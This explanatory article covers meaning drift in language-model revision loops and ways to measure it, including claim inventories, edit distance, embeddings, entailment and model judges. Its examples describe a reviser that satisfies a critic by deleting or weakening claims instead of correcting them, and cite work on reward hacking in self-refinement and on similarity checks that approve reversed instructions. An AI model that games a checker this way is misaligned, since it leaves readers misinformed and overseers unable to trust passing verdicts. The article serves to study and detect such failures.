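# Meaning drift when language models repeatedly revise text to satisfy a critic

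## How revision loops work and what counts as a change of meaning

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting it a word or part of a word at a time. It can also rewrite existing text, including its own, and developers increasingly have it do so in a *revision loop*, where a critic comments on the draft, the model rewrites it, and the cycle repeats until a stopping rule ends it. The loop tends to improve the text by whatever standard the critic applies, but it can also cause *semantic drift*, an unrequested change in what the text says or what it is for. A text that has drifted can look just as polished as one that hasn't.

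### The loop, step by step

The loop starts from a draft, called the *source text*, which is the baseline for every later version, whoever wrote it. A *critic* judges the draft. The critic may be a second language model, a fact checker, a person, a test suite (a set of small programs that check whether software behaves as intended) or a compiler, which translates code into a form a machine can run and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. A model called the *reviser* then rewrites the text in response to the criticism. One criticism and one rewrite make a *round*. The critic then judges the new version, which gets a *pass* if the critic accepts it or its score clears a threshold.

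A revision loop needs a rule for when to stop. According to *Define outcomes*, the documentation for a loop that the AI company Anthropic offers to developers, an evaluation result of "satisfied" ends the work and "needs revision" starts another cycle, up to a cap of three iterations by default and twenty at most. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a stricter rule in Rethlas, a system that writes mathematical proofs and stops only when its verifier reports no critical errors and no gaps. Which rule ended a run matters when judging its output, because a text returned at the cap never passed the evaluation.

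Some experiments leave the critic out, to see what rewriting does on its own. In such a chain a round is just one rewrite. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, write it as

$$V_{t+1} = R(V_t),$$

where $V_0$ is the source text and $R$ is the reviser working under a fixed instruction. A *fixed point* is a text that the reviser returns unchanged, so that $V_{t+1} = V_t$. Models often go on fiddling with hyphens and commas, so Wu and colleagues also use a looser version: for two steps running, the character edits must stay under 2% of the longer text's length and the word count must move by less than 3%. A fixed point shows that the reviser has finished. It shows nothing about the distance from $V_0$, since a text could lose half its claims in the first round and then sit still for good.

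Another kind of chain is the *round trip*, a transformation followed by its inverse, such as translating a text into Thai and back. Round trips are useful for experiments because the output should match the original, so researchers know the right answer in advance.

### Where the method comes from

Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine in 2023. A single model writes an answer, gives feedback on it in ordinary language, uses the feedback to write a better one, and repeats. The model is not retrained, so any improvement has to come from the text in its context. Wu and colleagues point out that this early line of work focused mainly on whether the output got better, rather than on what happens to a text over many rewrites.

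Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had already used critique and revision for a different purpose, making training data. They gave a model a prompt written to elicit harmful advice, then asked it to criticise its answer against a written principle and rewrite the answer accordingly. The rewritten answer has the same format as the first, so the cycle can repeat. They ran four rounds per prompt, each time drawing a principle at random from a set of sixteen, and finally trained a model on the revisions from every round. By their own scoring, harmlessness rose with each revision while pure helpfulness fell. The revisions didn't need to preserve the first answer, because the prompt was designed to make it harmful and the goal was to move away from it.

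Most loops running in 2026 start from a draft that somebody wants to keep. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) describes a Microsoft report-writing product in which one model researches and drafts, and a second reviews the draft and then generates the improved report itself, so the critic is also the reviser. The stated aim is to strengthen the report "without turning the reviewer into a second author". On a benchmark of 100 research tasks, the largest gain over the single-model version was in breadth and depth of analysis, which the post attributes to finding missing angles and closing gaps in coverage. That is a little hard to reconcile with the stated aim, because a reviewer that fills gaps is writing new content.

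*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how an OpenAI team had its coding agent, Codex, write every line of an internal product, about a million lines in five months. (An agent is a model that works through a task using tools.) Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, responds to the feedback, and repeats this until all the agent reviewers are satisfied. Humans may also review the change, but they don't have to. Research agents work in much the same way. *Turing Agent* (2026) observes that systems for mathematics increasingly work by repeatedly generating, critiquing and revising proofs, and gives Rethlas as an example.

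### Wording, content and intent

A rewrite can change three things, and a short notice, invented for the purpose, will help to keep them apart:

> The Harrow Street footbridge closed on 3 March. Engineers found corrosion in two of its support cables. Repairs will cost £40,000, which the council has set aside. Until the bridge reopens in June, pedestrians should use the Mill Lane crossing.

*Wording* is the choice and order of words. Replacing "closed" with "shut" changes only the wording. *Content* is what the text asserts, such as the date, the corrosion and the cost. *Intent* is the text's purpose and stance, along with the constraints of the original brief (the instructions the writer started from). This notice is meant to tell people why they can't cross and where to go instead. A reviser could keep every claim but turn the notice into a complaint about public spending by opening with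 the £40,000 and adding a weary adjective.

Drift covers content and intent. Wording is free to move, though the size of an edit is a poor guide to which of the three has changed. A claim can fail to survive in four ways:

- *omission*: the claim disappears, as when the notice no longer gives the month of reopening;
- *distortion*: the claim becomes a different one, with May in place of June;
- *addition*: a claim turns up that the source text did not contain;
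- *change of strength*: the claim becomes more or less certain or general, as when "will cost" turns into "may cost".

The last of these takes one word, and a reader skimming for differences would probably file it under style.

Instructions can forbid some of these changes in advance. Wu and colleagues told their reviser not to remove important information, introduce new information or change the meaning of any statement. These rules correspond closely to omission, addition and distortion, but the model must still decide what counts as important. Rethlas protects intent more bluntly. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* explains that each draft proof must end with the main theorem in its verbatim original form. The lemmas can change from round to round, but the system can't get a proof accepted by proving an easier theorem instead.

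A *requested change* is one that the critic or the user explicitly called for, and it is not drift, however large. In the example that Bai and colleagues use to explain their method, a user wants help getting into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The model is then instructed to rewrite its answer to remove all harmful or illegal content. The revision advises against the whole idea and keeps nothing of the original answer, as the instruction required. Permission can also come from the brief. On Anthropic's engineering blog, a developer describes a loop for designing web pages in which the reviser was allowed, after each evaluation, to refine its design or switch to an entirely different one. Asked for a Dutch art museum's website, it spent nine iterations on a dark landing page and replaced it in the tenth with a three-dimensional gallery. The result was still a website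 for a Dutch art museum, so the redesign preserved the intent of the request.

A critic's requests can also add content. *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026) describes a run of Anthropic's loop in which a model wrote a one-page brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars. The critic, which the paper calls the grader, sent back the first draft partly because it discussed demand charges (fees based on a customer's peak power draw) without giving a figure. In response, the next version added a figure of $20 per kilowatt.

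This definition excuses any change the critic asked for, including changes a better critic would never have requested. Bai and colleagues read samples from their largest model and found that its critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. A low drift figure therefore shows that the reviser followed its instructions, but not whether those instructions were good. Vague requests cause a different problem. "Make this clearer" is a request for new wording, so a reviser that responds by cutting a difficult qualification has drifted, even if the critic approves.

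### One fault, two ways past the critic

Suppose the footbridge notice goes to a fact checker that has the engineers' inspection report and the council's plans. The report lists four corroded cables, but the notice lists only two. The rest of the notice is correct. The two runs of the loop below each last two rounds and start from the same source text and the same first criticism.

| | Branch A | Branch B |
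|---|---|---|
| First criticism | The report does not support "two" cables. | The report does not support "two" cables. |
| After round 1 | "Engineers found corrosion in four of its support cables." | "Engineers found some corrosion in its support cables." |
| Second criticism | Give the date of the inspection. | "Some corrosion" is too vague to check. |
| After round 2 | "At an inspection on 1 March, engineers found corrosion in four of its support cables." | No sentence about corrosion. The first sentence now ends "closed on 3 March as a precaution". |
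| Verdict | Pass | Pass |

Branch A is a *repair*, a revision that removes the fault the critic found and keeps the rest of the content. The new date is an addition, but the critic asked for it. Branch B is a *loss of substance*, a revision that passes by deleting, weakening or replacing content instead of correcting it. The critic asked for the right number, but the reviser made the claim vaguer. When the critic objected and asked for something it could check, the reviser dropped the claim and added a phrase of its own. The critic never asked it to remove the corrosion. People reading the final notice will learn that the bridge closed "as a precaution" but not that four of its cables were corroded, and nothing in the checker's documents contradicts the phrase.

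*Claim retention* measures the difference as the share of the source text's claims that survive unchanged in meaning, excluding those that somebody asked to remove or change. Apart from the faulty count of cables, the notice makes six claims: the closing date, the corrosion, the cost, the money set aside, the month of reopening and the detour. Branch A keeps all six and branch B keeps five. This result depends on treating "there is corrosion" and "it affects two cables" as separate claims. If they are counted as one, that claim is excluded as a requested change and both branches score 100%. Retention also ignores additions, so adding "as a precaution" does not lower branch B's score.

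A less clear-cut case from real use involves Rethlas, which has to quote in full every outside result it cites. For a proof about algebraic groups, it needed a theorem from a copyrighted book, and quoting that theorem would have meant reproducing protected text. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that the system instead cited a freely available survey, which states only part of the theorem and omits the assertion the proof relied on. The proof was otherwise correct. Rethlas seems to have avoided the book from the start, so no revision lost anything, but the pressure was the same as in branch B because the citation rule was easier to satisfy with the wrong reference than with the right one.

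### What the critic never sees

Both branches pass because of the inputs the critic receives. In most of these systems, these are only the current version, $V_t$, and a standard, $S$, which may be a rubric, a set of documents, or a list of tests. The verdict is then $c(V_t, S)$. Because the source text $V_0$ is not an input, a version that lost a claim during revision gets the same verdict as an identical version that never contained it.

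Developers deliberately limit what critics see. Models, like human authors, tend to accept their own proofs, so the Rethlas verifier starts afresh on every submission and reads only the draft and its references. The grader in Nowicki and Bhat's loop likewise starts with "nothing but the rubric and the artifact". The writer's reasoning can't sway the grader because the grader never sees it, but the grader also has no memory of the previous draft.

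A good rubric partly makes up for the grader's lack of memory of earlier drafts. The rubric for the charging brief lists seven topics with a specific standard for each, so the grader would have caught a revision that deleted the section on demand charges. But it doesn't catch the loss of material that the rubric doesn't list. In the same run, the first draft gave the charging company EVgo's net loss for one quarter, $28.2 million, and cited a news site. The grader objected to the news site because the rubric required an official filing. The next version gave the full-year loss, $126.7 million, although the objection was to the source and not the figure. The full-year loss may well serve the brief better, and the quarterly one may have survived elsewhere on the page. The grader had no reason to mention the change in its later reports, and it didn't.

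Some critics can also see earlier drafts. In an essay-editing experiment in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), the judge could see one or three previous iterations when it wrote its feedback. However, its rubric covered grammar, depth, detail and style, but not whether the essay still told its original story. Seeing earlier drafts helps a critic catch changes of meaning only if someone has told it to compare them with the current one.

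## Listing what must survive and comparing versions claim by claim

Comparing two versions requires a record of the first one's content. The most useful kind is a *claim inventory*, a numbered list of every claim in the source text, written before the first revision. Someone who writes the list later can easily skew it towards the version they already prefer.

Comparing versions claim by claim is an idea from fact-checking. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) split biographies written by language models into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and checked each fact against Wikipedia. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. They are also too coarse for comparing revisions, because a rewritten sentence can keep three of its claims and lose the fourth.

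This example and its figures are invented. A council officer has written a paragraph to help councillors decide whether to keep paying for a night bus. The brief limits the paragraph to 120 words.

> The N14 night bus ran as a trial from January to June. It carried 9,200 passengers against a target of 12,000, most of them on Fridays and Saturdays. The last bus left at 3.10 a.m. The buses were blue. Fares covered 38% of the running costs. In a survey, most passengers said they would otherwise have taken a taxi, but only 140 people replied. The hospital opens a new wing in October, which may bring in more passengers. The council should not make the route permanent unless the hospital shares the cost.

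### Splitting the source text

The editor (whoever keeps the record for the revision loop) splits the paragraph into single claims and writes next to each one what a rewrite could damage.

| No. | Claim | Watch for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The N14 ran as a trial from January to June. | dates |
| 2 | It carried 9,200 passengers. | number |
| 3 | The target was 12,000 passengers. | number |
| 4 | Most passengers travelled on Fridays and Saturdays. | "most" |
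| 5 | The last bus left at 3.10 a.m. | number |
| 6 | The buses were blue. | |
| 7 | Fares covered 38% of the running costs. | number |
| 8 | Most passengers surveyed said they would otherwise have taken a taxi. | "most", "said" |
| 9 | Only 140 people replied to the survey. | number; limits claim 8 |
| 10 | The hospital opens a new wing in October. | date |
| 11 | The new wing may bring in more passengers. | hedge |
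| 12 | The council should not make the route permanent unless the hospital shares the cost. | stance, condition |

Two further lines record the brief, which is that the text must help councillors decide and stay under 120 words. A version either meets these requirements or doesn't, so they aren't part of the count.

Claim 12 has two parts but stays as one claim, because without the "unless" it would be a flat rejection, which the officer never wrote. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives a similar example, a sentence that puts France's population at 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments. A tool that splits text into bare triples of subject, relation and object lists the 64.5 million as a standalone fact. The paper's own system attaches the exclusion to the figure, and is also instructed to keep negations and hedges such as "may" in the claim's main wording.

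Splitting claims too little also causes errors. According to *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, a 2026 paper on training models to split claims, a model that treats a compound statement as one unit tends to accept it on partial evidence. In an inventory, half of a compound claim could vanish and the editor might still mark it intact. A mechanical check helps catch such omissions. The splitting system described in *CREDENCE* (2026) requires every entity named in a sentence to appear in at least one claim, and an editor can apply the same rule to numbers.

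The last column of the table is a shorter version of the scheme in *Structured Claim-Level Discourse Representations for Dense Health Narratives* (Nilizadeh, Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues, 2026). The paper records a topic, a stance and six other properties for each claim in a set of health videos. These include whether the speaker is certain, hedging or quoting someone else, and whether the claim is conditional. In one example, two claims have the same topic and the same negative stance but differ on all six other properties. One is a statistic, and the other is a speaker's remark that the statistic is dramatic. A list that recorded only topic and stance would treat them as the same.

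Some of a text's meaning isn't contained in any single claim. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, warns that splitting a text into claims can preserve its truth but lose what it implies. Claim 9, for example, is meant to make readers cautious about claim 8. If a reviser drops claim 9, claim 8 becomes more persuasive even though its wording hasn't changed. The note "limits claim 8" tells the editor to check the two together.

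### Recording what each comment permits

When the critic comments, the editor writes down the change that the comment allows, before seeing the rewrite.

| Round | Critic's comment | Permitted change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Nobody needs the colour of the buses." | Delete claim 6. |
| 1 | "Put the recommendation positively." | Reword claim 12, keeping the condition. |
| 2 | "The part about money is heavy going." | Wording only. |
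| 3 | "The ending lacks conviction." | Wording only. |

The last comment is troublesome because a reviser may well read it as permission to drop the condition. The editor needs to find out whether the critic meant that before the rewrite, because afterward almost any change can pass for an answer to such a comment.

Each entry should be as narrow as the comment it is based on. In the brief on electric-car charging described earlier, the grader objected to citing a news site for a quarterly loss. The matching entry would be "replace the citation", which would not cover the reviser's switch to the full-year loss.

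### Marking the new version

After three rounds the critic accepts this:

> The N14 night bus, which night-shift workers rely on, ran as a trial from January to June, with the last bus leaving at 3.10 a.m. It carried 9,200 passengers against a target of 12,000, most of them on Fridays and Saturdays. Fares covered part of the running costs. In a survey, most passengers said they would otherwise have taken a taxi. The hospital opens a new wing in October, which may add passengers, and night buses in other towns have gained passengers after a slow start. The council should make the route permanent and ask the hospital to share the cost.

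The editor goes down the inventory and gives every claim one mark. Omissions are easy to spot with a list in hand. The harder job is telling a change of strength from a distortion, and an idea from philosophy helps. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, treat a claim as a commitment to a set of possible worlds, the ones in which it is true. A vaguer claim allows more worlds. They use this to have models give less specific answers when unsure, but it also sorts revisions. Write $W(c)$ for the worlds that the source claim allows and $W(c')$ for those that its replacement allows:

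| Relation | In plain words | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| $W(c) = W(c')$ | Each claim implies the other. | intact |
| $W(c) \subsetneq W(c')$ | Only the old claim implies the new one. | weakened |
| $W(c') \subsetneq W(c)$ | Only the new claim implies the old one. | strengthened |
| neither set contains the other | Neither implies the other. | distorted |

"Fares covered 38%" implies "fares covered part", but not vice versa, so claim 7 is weakened. The old and new recommendations do not imply each other, so claim 12 is distorted. Saying nothing is consistent with every possibility, as Jiang and colleagues point out about models that decline to answer. On this view, omission is the extreme case of weakening. This fits the footbridge notice, where "two cables" became "some corrosion" and then disappeared.

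The new text keeps eight of the twelve claims intact (1 to 5, 8, 10 and 11). It omits claim 6 by request and claim 9 without a request, weakens claim 7, and distorts claim 12. Checking the new text against the original also reveals two additions that the critic didn't ask for, the lifeline and the night buses in other towns.

### Why the source text stays the baseline

The recommendation did not flip in one go.

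| Version | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Source text | The council should not make the route permanent unless the hospital shares the cost. |
| Round 1 | The council should make the route permanent only if the hospital shares the cost. |
| Round 2 | The council should make the route permanent, with the hospital sharing the cost. |
| Round 3 | The council should make the route permanent and ask the hospital to share the cost. |

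The first step does what the critic asked and keeps the condition. In the second, the condition becomes part of the plan, and in the third it becomes a request that the hospital may refuse. An editor who compares each version only with the one before could accept all three as rewording. But the officer advised letting the route end if the hospital refuses, and someone following the final text would keep it.

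The same habit hides the other losses. Suppose the lifeline was added in round 1, the percentage was dropped in round 2, and the survey's size was dropped in round 3. An editor who compares neighbouring versions, and counts the recommendation as kept each time, finds 11 of 11 claims kept in the first round, 11 of 12 in the second, and 11 of 12 in the third, none of which looks alarming. The editor also treats the lifeline, from round 2 onwards, as a claim that later versions should preserve.

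Lost claims accumulate over repeated revisions. If each round keeps 95% of the previous version's claims and never restores a lost one, about 60% of the original claims remain after ten rounds ($0.95^{10}$).

### Counting and weighting

Claim retention leaves out the deletion that the critic requested:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{intact claims}}{\text{source claims} - \text{requested changes}} = \frac{8}{12 - 1} \approx 73\%$$

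Additions need a figure of their own, as a share of the new text. That text contains the eight intact claims, the weakened one, the distorted one and the two new ones, twelve in all:

$$\text{unrequested additions} = \frac{2}{12} \approx 17\%$$

Both versions happen to contain twelve claims, so a simple count would have shown no change.

The 73% score weights the time of the last bus and the recommendation equally. Min and colleagues state equal weight as an assumption of their method. It is reasonable for checking the facts in a biography but works badly for revision, because a text that keeps ten details and reverses its conclusion still scores 10 out of 11, or 91%. A councillor who acts on that text does the opposite of what the officer advised.

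Real edits do this too. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave models student essays on self-driving cars. One student argued that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps" America was not ready. A model with instructions to fix only grammar returned a sentence in which "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It still concluded that America was not ready, now without the "perhaps", so the essay gave a reason for the opposite of its own conclusion. (The model had also seen an expert's feedback on the essay's content. A record of requested changes would have to settle which instruction took priority.)

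One answer is to weight the claims before revision starts. Say the recommendation gets 10, the four claims that bear most directly on it (2, 3, 7 and 9) get 3 each, and the other six get 1 each. The intact claims then account for 12 of the 28 points, and retention falls to 43%. Someone else could defend quite different weights. A veto is simpler, and probably safer, because enough surviving details can still make up for a reversed conclusion in a weighted average. The editor names the few claims that matter most and sends back any version that distorts or loses one of them, whatever the percentage.

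### How reliably people and models split text

The comparison depends on the list of claims, and there is no natural point at which to stop splitting them. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, split the claim that California and New York banned plastic bags into one claim per state, and note that the splitting could continue down to "California exists". The number of claims therefore depends on the method. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, ran three methods on the same ChatGPT answers and got averages from 5.05 to 8.69 claims per answer. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, found that the number of claims faithful to the text in a set of model-written biographies ranged from 20 to 42 per biography, depending on the method.

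A retention of 73% under one method of splitting text into claims can't be compared with 73% under another. Within a single loop, this problem is easy to avoid by splitting the source text once and using that list of claims for every version. Each new version still needs splitting to find additions, which should be done with the same prompt and the same worked examples. Wanner and colleagues found signs that the examples shape the output more than the wording of the instruction does.

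When models split a text into claims, they seldom invent any, but they can miss many. Metropolitansky and Larson tested four methods using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Between 89% and 99% of the extracted claims followed from the source, but they covered only 56% to 92% of the checkable information. Bouchard and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, report much better results. Two of them read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. They found that one claim misstated its source, 13 made no sense alone, and only three claims had been missed. The sample was small, and the text was fairly plain encyclopedic prose. Missed claims matter most in a revision loop, because an unlisted claim can disappear from the text unnoticed.

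Some of the gaps are deliberate. Fact-checking tools skip claims that evidence can't settle, and Liu and colleagues tell their model to leave out opinions, predictions and recommendations. One of their worked examples is a paragraph that attacks a city's development plan, and the correct output is an empty list. These rules would remove claims 11 and 12 from the night-bus inventory, and claim 12 is the main point of the night-bus paragraph. Anyone who borrows a fact-checking prompt has to remove these exclusions first.

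Splitting can also alter a claim. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that the altered version may be true where the original was false, which makes the text look more accurate than it is. Nilizadeh and colleagues alter a claim in one of their own illustrations. A speaker says that people who qualify for testosterone therapy might notice a better mood, and the extracted claim is that *qualifying* can lead to a better mood. Keeping the original sentence beside each claim makes these changes easier to catch. Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence doesn't support. With their most thorough method, this removed 1.2 of 43.5 claims per biography.

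Rewriting claims so that they can be understood on their own can also add too much information. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, found that this happened in 1.7% to 9.6% of cases. Metropolitansky and Larson's system puts inferred context in square brackets, a practice worth copying.

People agree fairly well on which claims a text makes, particularly when they start from the same draft list. In *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025), three linguistics students corrected a model's list of claims from chatbot conversations. The overlap between their lists averaged 0.75, where 1 means identical lists. The students then labelled each claim, for instance as verifiable or contradicted, and their agreement was 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Experts revising a model's draft for Min and colleagues made more changes, splitting facts in 18% of cases and merging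 them in 34%.

It is harder to agree on the properties whose damage in a rewrite is easiest to miss. Nilizadeh and colleagues needed extensive reconciliation between experts to label their claims, because speakers often imply things or phrase them ambiguously, and they kept only the properties that experts could label reliably this way. Models did well on topic and stance but poorly on the other properties, including certainty. A model can reasonably draft the inventory, but a person should check the hedges and conditions. Practice helps people label more consistently. Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators, who decided whether sentences contained factual claims, raised their chance-corrected agreement from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final one.

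Smaller units are easier for models to judge. Bouchard and colleagues had two models grade the same material for correctness, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.78 to 0.84 on single claims, compared with 0.63 to 0.70 on whole sentences. Agreement was much lower, at about 0.4, when Liu and colleagues asked two model judges whether a condition had been wrongly attached to a claim. But such faults affected only 1% to 2% of claims, and chance-corrected agreement tends to be low for rare events.

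Doing this work by hand is slow but practical for a text that matters. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), two annotators who started from a model's draft needed 35.7 seconds per sentence, plus 48.2 seconds to resolve their disagreements. At that rate, a report of forty sentences would take just under an hour, and an editor working alone would skip the time spent resolving disagreements, which is more than half of the total.

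## Automatic measures of meaning change and what they miss

Checking every version by hand against a claim inventory is too slow when a loop produces a new version every few minutes, so people who run such loops often rely on a program that computes a score by comparing two versions. These scores can miss changes in meaning or count harmless rewording as a change, and most of the common ones do both.

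One line from an invented recipe can serve as a test:

> Melt 200 g of butter and let it brown.

A good measure of meaning change would flag a recipe revision that changes 200 g of butter to 800 g, or "let it brown" to "do not let it brown", but accept one that changes 200 g to 0.2 kg.

### Counting changed characters

The *edit distance* between two texts, $d(a,b)$, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer text puts it on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1:

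$$D(a,b) = \frac{d(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

| Revision | Characters changed | $D$ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 g | 1 | 1/38 ≈ 0.03 | four times the butter |
| "do not let it brown" | 7 | 7/45 ≈ 0.16 | reversed |
| 0.2 kg | 4 | 4/39 ≈ 0.10 | unchanged |

No edit-distance threshold sorts these edits correctly, because any threshold that accepts 0.2 kg also accepts 800 g. Measures that count shared words have the same weakness. The best known are BLEU, which counts short word sequences that the two texts share, and ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Edit distance can show whether the text changed at all, and the calculation also shows where.

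### Comparing embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that related texts get vectors pointing in similar directions. *Cosine similarity* measures the angle between two of them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. Software usually accepts a rewrite if the cosine is above a fixed threshold.

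Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a cosine-similarity check in a working system. The check was meant to stop rewrites that altered an instruction, and it flagged any that scored below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 edits that changed the meaning, and it flagged none of them. The lowest score was 0.832, and an edit that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" scored 0.9608. The check also approved all 15 faithful rewrites in the test, but since it approved everything, this doesn't show that it could distinguish faithful rewrites from altered ones.

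A stricter threshold would not have fixed the problem. Reversing an instruction usually changes only a word or two, while restating it faithfully in new words changes nearly all of them. In Frias's test texts, the overlap in vocabulary with the original was about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for full faithful rewrites (1 would mean the same set of words). A score that depends mostly on wording will therefore place the reversal closer to the original. Changes from "must" to "should" were the worst case. In the first of two test sets, every one of them scored closer to its original than any faithful rewrite did. The score did next worst on changed quantities and somewhat better on negation, where it was a little below chance.

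Embedding models are known to handle numbers poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 of them questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the figure, such as 20% and 5%. The models should have placed the correct answer closer to the question, but on average they did so only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With three-digit whole numbers like those in the recipe, the average was 50.6%. Some models did far better on some formats, up to 74% on decimals such as 0.8. The task was to match questions to answers, not to compare two versions of a text, but a model that can't place 20% closer than 5% to "over 15%" is unlikely to register much difference between 200 and 800.

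Cosine similarity between embeddings can miss negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.96 between two versions of a long sentence about research grants, one with "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available". Negating one of the sentences raised the cosine to 0.98. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), most general-purpose embeddings fail a similar test, in which a paraphrased headline should score closer to the original than a negated one. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compared how models responded to an inserted negation and to harmless insertions, and found that only some models distinguished the two.

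Swapped roles are even harder to detect from vocabulary, since "The snake bites the tiger" and "The tiger bites the snake" contain the same words. A paraphrase of the first sentence, "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent", shares only the word "tiger" with it. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) generates such pairs automatically. It parses a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, swaps two of the nodes, and turns the graph back into a sentence. It can also negate a verb, drop a detail, or substitute an opposite or a broader term. Two people who read 200 of the results agreed that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of them. The method is useful for testing a measure before relying on it.

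Embeddings do carry some of the missing information. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, the two best of nine configurations ranked a random pair correctly 79% to 90% of the time. But this information is hard to extract with a threshold, because the right threshold changes with the overlap. A correction that used both cosine and overlap was 75% accurate on the first of the two test sets and 53% accurate on the second, which came from a separate writing session; guessing would be 50% accurate. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) reports that retraining embeddings to be sensitive to such differences makes them generalise less well as search tools. Frias's data are small (ten pairs per condition, one annotator, one deployed system), so the exact rates may not hold for other data, but the mechanism probably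 does, since it depends on how people negate sentences.

### Entailment in both directions

Text $a$ *entails* text $b$ if anyone who accepts $a$ must also accept $b$. Models for natural language inference (NLI) estimate the probability of this for a pair of texts, along with the probability that they contradict each other. Two texts mean the same if each entails the other, so a two-way check takes the weaker direction:

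$$E_{\min} = \min\{P(a \Rightarrow b),\; P(b \Rightarrow a)\}$$

The direction in which entailment fails shows whether the revision weakened or strengthened the source text. The possible worlds in the claim inventory show the same thing, but here a model does the marking. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, call two texts equivalent when $E_{\min}$ is at least 0.7 and the probability of contradiction is below 0.2 in both directions. They call the texts contradictory when that probability is at least 0.6 in either direction.

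In principle, a natural language inference (NLI) model should judge the recipe correctly, marking 800 g and "do not" as contradictions and 0.2 kg as equivalent if it can convert units. When Frias tried an NLI model in place of the cosine check, it ranked a random pair of altered and faithful texts correctly 83% of the time on the first test set but 53% on the second. Amrollahi and colleagues point to a known bias in these models towards treating shared words as agreement, a problem that embeddings also have. They also found that wordy but faithful restatements tended to be classified as "strengthened".

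### Asking both texts the same questions

Another approach has a model write questions about the source text, answer them once from each version, and compare the answers. With $n$ questions, the score is the share of matching answers:

$$Q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[A_i(V_0) = A_i(V_t)\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. "How much butter?" reveals the 800 g, and the mismatched answers show what changed, which a cosine of 0.96 does not. But the score misses any change the questions don't cover. "What should the cook do with the butter?" could get the answer "melt it" from all three versions, and the score would miss the "not". Questions drawn from the source text also can't reveal additions, so a second set has to come from the revision. Someone must still decide whether "200 g" and "0.2 kg" are the same answer, which is the original problem of comparing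 meaning on a smaller scale. A claim inventory helps with coverage, because each numbered claim can supply at least one question.

### Asking a model to judge

The simplest method to set up is to give a language model both versions and ask whether they mean the same. A capable model will almost certainly catch 800 g in a one-line recipe. In longer texts, the surrounding text can affect the verdict. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) tested judges on planted changes such as "often" becoming "always". A DeepSeek model rejected that change when it was the only one. When the same change was part of a broader rewrite, the model noted the change but approved the text, explaining that the "minor 'often' to 'always' shift does not alter overall meaning". When given a checklist, it rejected the rewrite and pointed out a second change, in the scope of the last claim.

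This is a single case, but it suggests asking about numbers, negations, frequency and conditions one by one rather than about meaning in general. A review of 24 of the broader rewrites found that 20 contained some further, unintended change to what the text asserted. Anyone can run a similar test on their own judge. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) plants one change of meaning in one of two otherwise near-identical documents and measures how the similarity score changes.

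A high rate of "same meaning" verdicts may also reflect texts that barely changed. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for rewording text without altering its meaning, therefore reports edit distance alongside the judge's verdict. Its judge rated the meaning as intact in all of the reformatted texts and 74% of those with word-level changes. It gave low marks to rewrites of JSON, a structured data format, apparently because a judge of prose scores a change in structure as a change in meaning. There were only one or two such inputs, so the figure means little.

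### A score trained on human ratings

Translation researchers have metrics that learn from people's ratings. One of them, xCOMET, predicts how good a rater would find a translation and marks the words that look wrong. Kopanov and Atanasova (2026), in *Distinguishing Lexical Deviation from Semantic Resilience in LLM-Based Round-Trip Translation*, used it alongside BLEU and cosine similarity on 200 model-written passages in ten genres. They sent each passage through ten round trips via Bulgarian, Russian or Chinese, or a combination of two of them. The translators were Google Translate and three small language models. For two of these, after ten trips to Bulgarian and back, half of the passages (those written by the model Qwen 2.5) gave these averages:

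| Translator | BLEU | Cosine | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 0.454 | 0.925 | 0.331 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.431 | 0.956 | 0.559 |

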